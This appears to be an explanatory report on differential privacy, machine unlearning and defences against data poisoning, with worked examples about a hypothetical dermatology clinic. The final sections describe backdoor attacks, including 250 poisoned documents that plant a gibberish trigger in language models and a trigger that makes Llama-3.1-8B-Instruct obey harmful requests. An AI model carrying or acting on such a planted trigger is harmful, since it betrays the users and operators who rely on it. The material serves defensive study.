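At ε = 1, an attacker can do little better than name members and non-members of the training set at the same rate. At ε = 8, the stated figure alone sets almost no limit, because it allows the attacker to name members at nearly 3,000 times (e⁸) the rate of non-members. The fuller calculation gives a tighter limit, but still allows an attacker to identify up to about 8% of members while wrongly naming one non-member in a thousand.

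For the clinic's test, where half the photographs were members, the stated ε = 1 limits correct guesses to 73%, which is higher than the 68% the tester achieved. The fuller calculation lowers the limit to about 55% at ε = 1, but only to 80% at ε = 8. By this calculation, the clinic would need an ε of about 4 or less to prove that nobody could repeat the tester's result.

### Why researchers still use ε = 8

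Mokhtari and colleagues propose that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, because these values cover the range researchers usually consider and make methods comparable. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, but a hospital can't use it to decide which ε its patients should accept.

Practitioners use larger values of ε because accuracy can be poor at ε = 1. Defenders of ε near 8 add that the bound holds even against an extreme attacker, who knows every other record in the dataset and sees the noisy gradient at every step. Most real attackers see only the finished model, and known attacks on models trained at ε = 8 usually do much worse than the bound allows. Defenders also argue that a weak guarantee is better than none, since clipping and noise still make the model fit an unusual record less closely.

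These are good reasons to prefer ε = 8 to ordinary training. But an owner who relies on the failure of known attacks gives up much of what a proof offers, so a model trained at ε = 8 needs an audit with real attacks as well as a privacy accountant's calculation of ε.

### Choosing the unit and the settings

The trainer first chooses what counts as one record. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each image weakens to ε = 4 for a patient with four images, and δ grows too. To protect each patient instead, the trainer can combine all of a patient's records into one gradient and clip that, so that the patient's total influence stays within C.

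The right unit to protect depends on the data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protects whole users in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, because one person may have written many messages, but it protects single examples in a collection of mathematical web pages. The clinic should protect whole patients rather than single photographs, because an employer who recognises one photograph of a patient's arm learns as much as one who recognises three.

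Papers also use different definitions of datasets that differ in one record. Some definitions add or remove a record, and others replace one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same training run can have up to twice the ε under the replacement definition.

Mokhtari and colleagues set δ to the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n, where n is the number of records. For 50,000 patients that is 10⁻⁵, only half of 1/50,000. They also note that even a large change in δ often has little effect on ε, so the clinic might as well choose 10⁻⁶.

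The clipping length C has to suit the model. If C is too large, training adds more noise while most gradients stay the same. If it is too small, clipping distorts the average, because records with large gradients lose most of their extra weight. Mokhtari and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that results are highly sensitive to C, the noise, the learning rate and the batch size. Each trial run on private data also reveals something about it, so the clinic should do most of its tuning on public images.

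Larger batches reduce the noise in each update, but each record is also used in more updates. They are usually worthwhile for an owner with enough computing power. In Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification*, an ImageNet classifier reached 56% accuracy with batches of 1,024 and 10 passes through the data, at an ε of 9.8 × 10⁸. With batches 64 times as large and 64 times as many passes, accuracy rose to 57.2% and ε fell by a factor of nearly 15,000 to 6.7 × 10⁴, which is still too high to offer meaningful protection.

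Small datasets limit this approach. When Mokhtari and colleagues raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096, results improved in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert but not on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs with 35,126 training images. They kept training at 20 passes over the data, so the larger batch reduced the number of updates on EyePACS from nearly 700 to about 170.

### Starting from public data

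The most effective way to improve a private model is to train it first on public data, without noise, and use DP-SGD only for the private records. By then the network recognises edges, textures and shapes, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates. Trainers often freeze all but the last layers, which means DP-SGD adds noise to fewer numbers.

Pretraining on public data can greatly improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rao and colleagues report 56.4% for a model trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 1. Mokhtari and colleagues reached 94.7% at the same ε with a WideResNet pretrained on ImageNet. But ImageNet contains many images of animals and vehicles, which are also the subjects of CIFAR-10, so the public data already covered much of what the model had to learn.

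Medical images are a harder test. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a large public model, trained on two billion captioned web pictures, without showing it any private images (ε = 0). On EyePACS it did no better than guessing. Even after private training of a last layer, it did worse than a smaller network that had started from ImageNet. On CheXpert the large model did better than the smaller one. The techniques De and colleagues used to raise private accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% also gave mixed results on both medical datasets. The clinic therefore needs to compare starting points on skin photographs, ideally public ones.

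For text, developers can also tune the mixture of public data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* uses part of the privacy budget to decide how much to take from each of 16 public sources, and the rest to fine-tune a language model with 355 million weights. On the Enron emails at ε = 1, this lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an equal mixture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

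Private fine-tuning protects only the data used in that stage. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, applies it to a code-completion model that had already been trained on other code. Anything the model memorised earlier stays in the weights. The clinic therefore can't repair its present classifier by training it further with DP-SGD. It has to start again from public weights and take the old model offline.

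### NIST's guidelines

In March 2025 NIST published its final guidance on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It organises the questions into a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes, termed privacy hazards, but sets no acceptable ε. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". He also warned that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

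The draft by Near and Darais (2023) gives more specific advice. The final version probably kept it, since Howarth described the changes as making the language more precise. Two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if one protects a single record and the other a whole person. Owners should use existing software libraries where possible, because differentially private algorithms are as easy to get wrong as cryptography. They also have to secure the raw data, since a leak would make the guarantee worthless.

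The advice about libraries is easy to follow, since Opacus, which Mokhtari and colleagues used, works with the common PyTorch software, and Google has released JAX Privacy. Errors in the proofs are harder to rule out. Mokhtari and colleagues mark every new result on their public leaderboard as unverified until somebody has reproduced it and checked the privacy argument.

### What privacy costs an image classifier

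The table gives Mokhtari and colleagues' results on the two medical datasets. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill case above a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 50%. The privacy guarantee is for each individual image. ScatterNet uses hand-designed image filters and needs no public data.

| Dataset and model | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
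|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, ScatterNet with a small network | None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS, WideResNet | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| CheXpert, ScatterNet with a small network | None | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CheXpert, WideResNet | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| CheXpert, best published | Larger ImageNet | 86.3% | – | 89.2% | 93.7% |

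The last figure in the bottom row comes from a different method with a smaller public dataset, so that row compares the best private result with the best non-private one. A private model can score close to its non-private counterpart simply because both are mediocre. The highest EyePACS result in the table is 83.6%, while the best non-private model that Mokhtari and colleagues cite reached 95.1%.

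EyePACS is closer in size to the clinic's dataset. On EyePACS, the WideResNet gained ten points between ε = 1 and ε = 3 but less than two between ε = 3 and ε = 8. Raising ε from 3 to 8 also increases the share of members that an attacker might identify at an FPR of 0.1% from about 0.9% to 8%. If results on the clinic's photographs were similar, ε = 3 would be a much better choice than ε = 8.

Some higher accuracy figures come from weaker privacy guarantees. Rao and colleagues reach 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without public data, far above DP-SGD's 56.4%, but their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public. That may suit a dataset whose labels are already published, but the clinic's labels are diagnoses, which need protection too.

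Private training also takes more computation and memory, because DP-SGD has to compute and clip a separate gradient for each record, while ordinary training can compute one for the whole batch. The team that worked on the Enron emails adjusted only the last two layers and the output of its model because its processors ran out of memory.

### VaultGemma and other private language models

Google used differential privacy from the start when training VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. The report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly released model of this kind. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a document appeared several times in the training data, each copy counted as a separate unit.

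The team used scaling laws for private training, which relate the loss to model size, number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size, to arrive at batches of about 518,000 sequences. With a noise multiplier of 0.61 and a billion weights, the noise in each averaged gradient has a length of about 0.04C. Batches of 4,096 would have made it 4.7C, while an average of clipped gradients can be no longer than C. To process one batch, 2,048 chips each handled 64 groups of four sequences, one group at a time. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset.

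To test for memorisation, the team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

The table compares its accuracy with that of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

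| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

*VaultGemma* puts private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. That estimate seems fair for ARC-E but generous to private training for HellaSwag, where GPT-2 is nearly nine points ahead of VaultGemma. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

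The loss is largest on TriviaQA and smallest on SIQA. This fits the effect of clipping and noise, which obscure a particular fact found in only a few sequences more than a general pattern found in millions. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model and found it less factually accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

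They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. The protected unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The model then wrote articles on the same topics, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article. On topics in artificial intelligence, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned almost none of the new facts. On science topics the drop was smaller, from 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning to 53.5% at ε = 8.

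The automatic checker was imperfect, but five graduate students who rated a sample of the claims also found more unsupported ones from the private model. The private models replaced facts they had failed to learn with invented ones. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, because the private model often had lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one on the same topics. An owner who fine-tunes a language model privately should therefore check the facts in its output directly.

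In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only after it recurred several times, and under stricter privacy budgets even the highest frequencies they tried were not enough. DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from a few records, whether they contain a rare fact or a patient's secret. If the rare facts are public, the model's owner can include them in the pretraining data, where training adds no noise.

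## What differential privacy leaves exposed

Differential privacy limits only what a model reveals because of one particular record. An attacker may still learn a secret from several records together, from general patterns, or from text that was never in the training data.

### Secrets in more than one record

If a secret appears in k records, its guarantee weakens from ε to kε, as it does for a patient with k photographs. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers a single sequence of text. According to *VaultGemma*, the training mixture included documents from most sources fewer than three times, but documents from some sources as many as seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. A long document can also spread over several sequences, and a phone number can occur in many documents.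 The test that found no memorisation in VaultGemma did not single out repeated passages, so it is weak evidence about them.

A model can have a weak privacy guarantee and still not learn a secret. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or less, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass. For 60 copies, the formal limit at ε = 13 is ε = 780, which is effectively no protection, so the noise protected these facts far more than the formal guarantee requires. But the experiment was small, and the result may not carry over to VaultGemma, whose enormous batches average away much more of the noise.

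Protecting whole people instead of single records doesn't fully close this gap. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a language model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each, and clipped one combined update from each user. Even this approach doesn't cover what other people write about a user. If ten friends discuss her illness, their posts stay in the training data when hers are removed.

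### Facts about groups and strangers

The two datasets in the definition differ in one record, so they contain almost the same share of women, smokers or melanomas, and differential privacy does not hide that share. Estimating it from a model is called property inference. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of the proportion of women in a dataset for detecting smiles. One attack trains many models on datasets with different proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from the model. If the target model generates text or images, the attacker can generate samples and count those with the property, as *QuanText* (2026) describes.

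Suppose 5,000 of the clinic's 50,000 photographs show something suspicious. Removing 1,000 of these would lower the share from 10% to about 8%. At ε = 1 per photograph, the guarantee for a change of that size is ε = 1,000, so an insurer could learn the share even if the guarantee holds. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) notes that most private methods try to keep aggregate statistics as accurate as possible. An owner who must hide a proportion needs another definition of privacy. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) adapts one that makes whole distributions hard to distinguish. Its methods lowered the accuracy of a property inference attack and kept the data far more useful than applying differential privacy to an entire group did.

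Attribute inference means working out an unknown trait of a person from other facts about them. Suppose the clinic trains a differentially private model to recognise from skin damage who takes anti-rejection drugs for a transplanted organ. An employer could run it on a job applicant's holiday photograph. If the applicant never visited the clinic, the training data contains no record of them to remove, and the model would give the same answer whatever the value of ε.

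Differential privacy limits attribute inference that relies on a memorised record. A tester can check whether an attack relies on memorisation by running it on people inside and outside the training data. If it succeeds equally often on both groups, retraining with a smaller ε won't help unless it makes the model too inaccurate to recognise the attribute.

### The model and the text it receives

Differential privacy assumes that anyone may see the trained model, so it does not limit copying. A rival could upload 100,000 skin photographs to the clinic's website, record the answers and use them to train its own classifier. The copy would reveal no more about the patients than the original's ε allows, but the clinic would lose the value of its work. The rival would also have a substitute model for preparing evasion attacks.

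The definition also does not cover text that reaches a language model at the time of use. Many applications add hidden instructions or documents from a database to the user's question. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes an assistant at ε = 1 and lets it retrieve patients' files. The assistant can quote a file word for word, because noise was added to the training updates but not to the retrieved file or the answer. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction and leaks from user interactions as separate attacks.

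Private forms of retrieval exist, but Ramesh and colleagues note that a privacy guarantee is hard to maintain over multiple queries. For the clinic, a better protection is to check who is asking and retrieve only the files that person may read.

### The dispute over public pretraining

Differentially private fine-tuning also leaves a model's pretraining data unprotected. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such models private when they were pretrained on data from the web. They describe a man, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 could complete from his name. He had posted the number years earlier with some technical documents. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1, the model might still output his number.

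Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that a model can cause new harm even when it repeats personal information that was already online, because it spreads that information into new contexts. They compare this to the harm someone causes by collecting scattered personal details and publishing them together. Some people also never chose to publish their information. GPT-2's training data included the transcript of a chat among people who probably didn't know it had been recorded.

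Another main objection to pretraining on public data is that benchmarks overlap with that data, as CIFAR-10 does with ImageNet. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on any of its images, which amounts to ε = 0. Good results on such a benchmark don't show that private training will work on medical records. The best pretrained models may also be too large to run on a user's own device, in which case people would have to send private inputs to a company's servers.

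In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023), Thaker, Wu and colleagues tested the benchmark objection on three tasks that CLIP could not already do well. Without further training, CLIP was 51.2% accurate at detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes, where guessing gives 50%, and 1.64% accurate at sorting satellite images into 62 classes. The third task used another set of satellite images. On all three, private training that started from CLIP's features beat private training from scratch, by up to 67%.

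Public data help because a model can learn useful features from them even when it can't learn the task itself. During private training, it has to learn only how to combine those features, which takes fewer records than learning everything from the raw image. But on the lymph node images, the only medical task, the improvement was at most 4%.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger medical evidence. Its pretrained model reached an AUC of 89.24% when fine-tuned on the CheXpert X-rays at ε = 8, compared with 89.97% without privacy. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini accept this as evidence that pretraining can help in specialised fields, but object that the study included no model trained from scratch for comparison. Mokhtari and colleagues later trained a small network on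 CheXpert without public data, and it reached 79.7% at the same ε. Pretraining may not account for the whole gap, because the methods differ, but the evidence that it helps is now fairly strong.

The objection about sensitive web data still applies. *SynBench* (2025) found about half of the training samples of one supposedly private dataset, HoC, in a large public collection of web text. Datasets with more overlap also tended to be more vulnerable to membership inference.

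Fine-tuning data may leak despite differential privacy even when it doesn't overlap with the pretraining data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack on a privately fine-tuned language model ranked a random example from the fine-tuning data above a random example from outside it. At ε = 8, the attack did so on average 78% of the time for data similar to the pretraining data and 73% of the time for dissimilar data. New passages from one of the pretraining sources leaked as much as passages the model had already seen in pretraining.

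These figures need caution because at ε = 0.1 the averages were still 64% and 61%, although the definition should allow at most about 55%. (Swapping a member with a non-member changes two records, so the odds can rise by at most a factor of e^0.2, ignoring δ.) Something else must have helped the attack, such as a difference between the two sets of records or an error in the training. A simpler attack at ε = 8 showed an effect in the same direction but much smaller, with 55% on similar data and 51% on dissimilar data.

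Private pretraining closes most of this gap but lowers accuracy, as it did for VaultGemma. Google still built VaultGemma's vocabulary of word pieces without differential privacy. An owner who starts from public weights should at least state which data the guarantee covers, and prefer weights trained on data that was curated or used with people's consent.

### Unequal accuracy

Clipping and noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this with handwritten digits by cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. A model trained the ordinary way still classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on eights and 98% on twos.

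Accuracy on eights fell mainly because training combined gradient clipping with noise. Clipping alone lowered it only to 93%. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, so each needed a strong influence on the update. At the start of training, the average gradient for eights had a length of 12, while those of the other digits were below 3. Clipping to length 1 removed most of that advantage, and the noise was large compared with what remained. The usual correction is to show the rare examples more often, but this increases each one's influence and so breaks the limit on which the privacy guarantee depends.

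Berrada and colleagues reached a more hopeful result on a second set of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, where the gaps in AUC between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger at ε = 8 than without privacy. This is compatible with the earlier finding because their private model lost less than two points of AUC overall, which left little loss to distribute unevenly. Within a group, AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a group can keep its AUC and still have more missed cases if its scores drop below the threshold that the clinic uses for everyone. The clinic should therefore count missed cases separately for each skin tone and for rare diagnoses.

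### Faults that void the guarantee

A coding mistake can remove the protection without causing an error message. For example, DP-SGD requires clipping each record's gradient before averaging, but a programmer might clip only the average. In a batch of 4,096 records, one record with a huge gradient could then reverse the entire update, and the noise would be thousands of times too small to hide its influence. Training would run normally, and accuracy might even improve. Noise generated from a random seed that an attacker knows also gives no protection, because the attacker can regenerate and subtract it.

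Smaller shortcuts make the stated ε too low. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that they used batches of fixed size, although the calculation assumes random sizes. They also calculated ε for 60,000 digits when the reduced dataset had 54,649, and they left repeated training runs out of the calculation. Berrada and colleagues give a rough formula in which ε is proportional to the batch size divided by the number of records. By that formula, correcting the number of records alone would raise ε from 6.23 to about 6.8. An understated ε hardly matters in an experiment on digits, but if a hospital understated it, patients would have no way of noticing.

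Fixed batch sizes are possible if the privacy calculation allows for them. VaultGemma's team drew records at random, padded batches that were too small, cut those that were too large, and used an accounting method designed for this. Padding made up less than 2% of the batches.

### Removing duplicates

Some owners can retrain their model but cannot accept the loss of accuracy from differential privacy. They can instead search the training data for identical or nearly identical records and keep one copy of each. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so this removes some of the easiest targets for attackers.

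*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested the effect of repetition by planting conversations containing secrets in a language model's pretraining data 1, 4 or 16 times. Most types of secret leaked significantly only at 16 copies. But secrets made of rare tokens leaked more than the others however often they appeared, and leaked somewhat even with a single copy. Removing duplicates would therefore have prevented much, but not all, of the leakage.

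A model also trains on a single copy many times if training makes repeated passes over the data. After 15 passes, Ramesh and colleagues' non-private GPT-2 had learned facts that appeared once per pass. Deduplication does not limit the influence of the remaining copy, and a search for similar text can miss the same secret in different words. Deduplication works better alongside differential privacy. If VaultGemma's training data had contained only one copy of each short document, the guarantee for those documents would have been ε = 2 rather than up to 14.

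### Restricting or perturbing outputs

An owner who cannot retrain a model can still change its outputs. Besides hiding the model's confidence scores, the clinic could round them or add noise. A language model's owner can hide the probabilities of individual tokens and block answers that match the training text.

These measures do obstruct attacks. Marek and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, partly because those models don't reveal the detailed probabilities the attack needs. But being unable to test the models doesn't show that they leak little, and other membership attacks need only the label. A filter for exact matches can also miss a passage in capitals or in translation, a problem that Ippolito and co-workers discuss in their 2023 paper *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*.

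An attacker can remove most of the random noise in the answers by repeating a query and averaging the results. If the clinic adds fresh noise of 10 percentage points to each score, uploading the same photograph 100 times lets the attacker reduce the noise to 1 point. Noise could in principle provide differential privacy, but only if the owner knew how much one training record can change an answer, and nobody has a useful limit on that for an ordinary neural network. A method called PATE avoids this problem by training many models on separate parts of the data and adding noise to their votes. One record can then change only one vote, but the owner has to train all the models.

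### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Retraining without those records does this exactly. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, typically by raising the loss on the records to forget while keeping it low on the rest. They take far less computation than retraining and suit an owner who has to delete one person's data on request.

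A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, concludes that methods based on raising the loss often suppress knowledge rather than erase it. Forgotten content can return when somebody fine-tunes the model on related but harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that recovered it just by rephrasing or translating a question. But recovering an answer does not always prove that the information survived. *SoK* warns that one attack, which adjusts the model's input numbers directly, can produce knowledge that the model never had.

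Image classifiers have the same problem. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) examined models that had unlearned a whole class. Images of that class still formed a cluster in the model's internal features, and a few samples were enough to restore the class.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why language models easily relearn what they were made to forget. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most, and further training reverses those changes. Their method targets the minor components and resisted relearning substantially better on three datasets.

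The strongest results suggest that a model doesn't always recover forgotten facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget facts on five topics, then retrained it on two of those topics. After 1,000 steps, the model correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. A rival method designed to resist relearning reached 58% in a separate test with harmless data. Sixty questions is a small sample, and the results cover only the kinds of retraining tested.

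Newer unlearning methods still fail harder tests. An AI judge scored *BLADE* (2026) at 0.970 for forgetting some facts while keeping others, against 0.828 for the next best method, PDU. Both deteriorated after one pass of training on the forgotten text. Attacks that start with little or none of that text are a greater danger to privacy, because an attacker who already has it doesn't need the model to reveal it. *TRACE* (October 2026) concerns attacks of this kind, which reconstruct text from approximately unlearned models without access to the data.

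Deleting a record can draw attention to it. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after the deletion can look for text that the older copy predicts much better. This can work even when the model is retrained from scratch without the record, because the record still influences the older copy. Differential privacy limits what such comparisons reveal, because models trained with it barely depend on any one record.

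Approximate unlearning has no comparable limit. Its tests show that particular attempts at recovery failed, and they don't cover records that nobody asked to delete. If one patient asked the clinic to remove her photographs, unlearning might reduce the trace they left in the classifier, but the tester who recognised 68% of the photographs correctly could still try to recognise those of the other 49,999 patients.

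## Repairing models trained on poisoned data

Unlearning starts from a list of records to forget, which the owner of a poisoned model rarely has. The owner may not even know that somebody tampered with the data. The owner can try to find the bad records before training, limit the influence of any that are missed, or correct the finished model. Each of these remedies depends on some assumption about the attack and fails when the attacker violates it.

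### Filtering the training data

Data sanitisation removes suspicious records before training. One early method that Vassilev and colleagues describe adds each record to the training set in turn and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. Records that plant a backdoor easily pass this test because they barely change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Later filters examine a network's internal features, the numbers that its last layers compute for each image. Suppose an attacker puts a patch on some pictures of ships and labels them "frog". The features of these pictures may still resemble those of ships more than those of frogs. Activation clustering splits each class into groups and looks for a group that doesn't belong, while the spectral signatures method looks for images that lie far out in an unusual direction. Both methods assume that poisoned records are outliers. Vassilev and colleagues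 note that such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, so an attacker can avoid them by poisoning fewer records.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared several filters on CIFAR-10. They planted a trigger in part of the training data, applied each filter and trained a new model on the remaining data. The table gives each new model's accuracy on test images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 87% without a filter, so a figure close to 87% means the backdoor is gone.

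| Filter | Wrong labels, 1.5% of data | Wrong labels, 5% | Correct labels, 5% | Correct labels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90% | 10.67% | 41.89% | 52.08% |
| Activation clustering | 19.68% | 10.82% | 51.05% | 56.78% |
| Spectral signatures | 30.99% | 13.33% | 85.60% | 71.93% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.15% | 85.18% | 86.11% | 71.27% |
| Strongest feature | 85.06% | 83.72% | 84.79% | 84.66% |

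In the "correct labels" columns, the attacker altered only images that already belonged to the target class, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned records don't help the model classify clean ones. That held for three of these attacks but apparently not for the last, where training on a picture of a frog with a patch on it still helps the model recognize frogs in clean pictures.

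### Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also created a backdoor by pasting hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and leaving the label "cat" unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when they put a hat on something else. The altered pictures were still correctly labeled, and cats in hats do exist. Some backdoors arise without an attacker. A model trained on unaltered ImageNet data can answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture, and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

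The same dataset can therefore arise because an attacker pasted in the hats or because the photographers happened to like cats in hats. A filter that has only the dataset must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them. This is why Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Filters can still be useful, but an owner should ask what assumption a filter relies on and whether an attacker could easily violate it. For example, a filter that looks for small triggers would miss the hat.

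They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more image with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on images that have it. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. The method in the last row of the table estimates strength by training 100,000 small models on random halves of the data. It then searches for a group of images that strongly influence the model's answers on each other, and removes the most suspicious 10%.

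The method worked against all eight attacks the researchers tried and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 to 3.3 points. But in one test with 5% poison, a subset of half the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by using smaller subsets and removing 20% of the images. They noticed the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a model's owner wouldn't have that information.

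A feature the model learned by accident sometimes needs the same repair as one an attacker planted. Suppose the clinic's dermatologists usually placed a ruler beside moles that worried them. The classifier might learn to flag rulers, and anyone could exploit that. As with a planted ruler, the owner could remove or crop those photographs, or add photographs of harmless moles with rulers. The feature's origin still matters when the owner decides whether to trust other records from the same source.

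### Defences that do worse than none

Filters can also discard good records and keep bad ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, using models that predict a number, such as a loan's interest rate or a house's price. Their attacker balances damage to the model against the risk of detection, which keeps the poisoned records close to the genuine ones.

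One study tested three defences from the literature on robust training. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors, the Huber method gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes records with unusual gradients. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Even against attacks not designed to avoid detection, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

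A small invented example shows how this can happen. Eight genuine measurements are 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14 and 16, with an average of 10. An attacker adds two more values of 16, matching the largest genuine one, which raises the average to 11.2. The owner knows that two values are false and applies TRIM's rule, which drops the two values furthest from the current average. This removes 4 and 6, both genuine, and raises the average to 12.75, so the defence more than doubles the error, from 1.2 to 2.75. Repeating the step changes nothing, because 4 and 6 are even further from the new average.

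The owner in this example at least knew the number of poisoned values. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the defences need this number and that real owners don't have it. Their method, BayesClean, doesn't need it. It computes a range of plausible values for each record, which widens when the data are inconsistent, and rejects records outside that range. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned. Another method, DUTI, also did well on most datasets by relying on a small set of records that the owner knows to be clean.

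The attacker in this study is unusually powerful, and knows the training data and the model and controls a large share of the records. Such an attacker is plausible for a factory whose sensors all have the same security flaw, but less so for a hospital archive. Each stealthy poison also does less damage. Still, the attacks weren't tailored to any of the defences, which makes their failures more worrying. An owner should compare the filtered and unfiltered models on a set of carefully verified records before keeping the filter. Building such a set is probably more worthwhile than building a more elaborate filter.

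### A few hundred documents

For language models, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter much more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

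The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

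This makes filtering harder, because the defender has to search more text as datasets grow while the attacker's work stays about the same. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the largest model's dataset would contain some 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 155,000 false alarms for 250 poisoned documents. That is too many to check by hand, but the owner could delete them all and lose very little data. Missed poison is a more serious problem, because an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% can plant 2,500 documents and still get 250 through.

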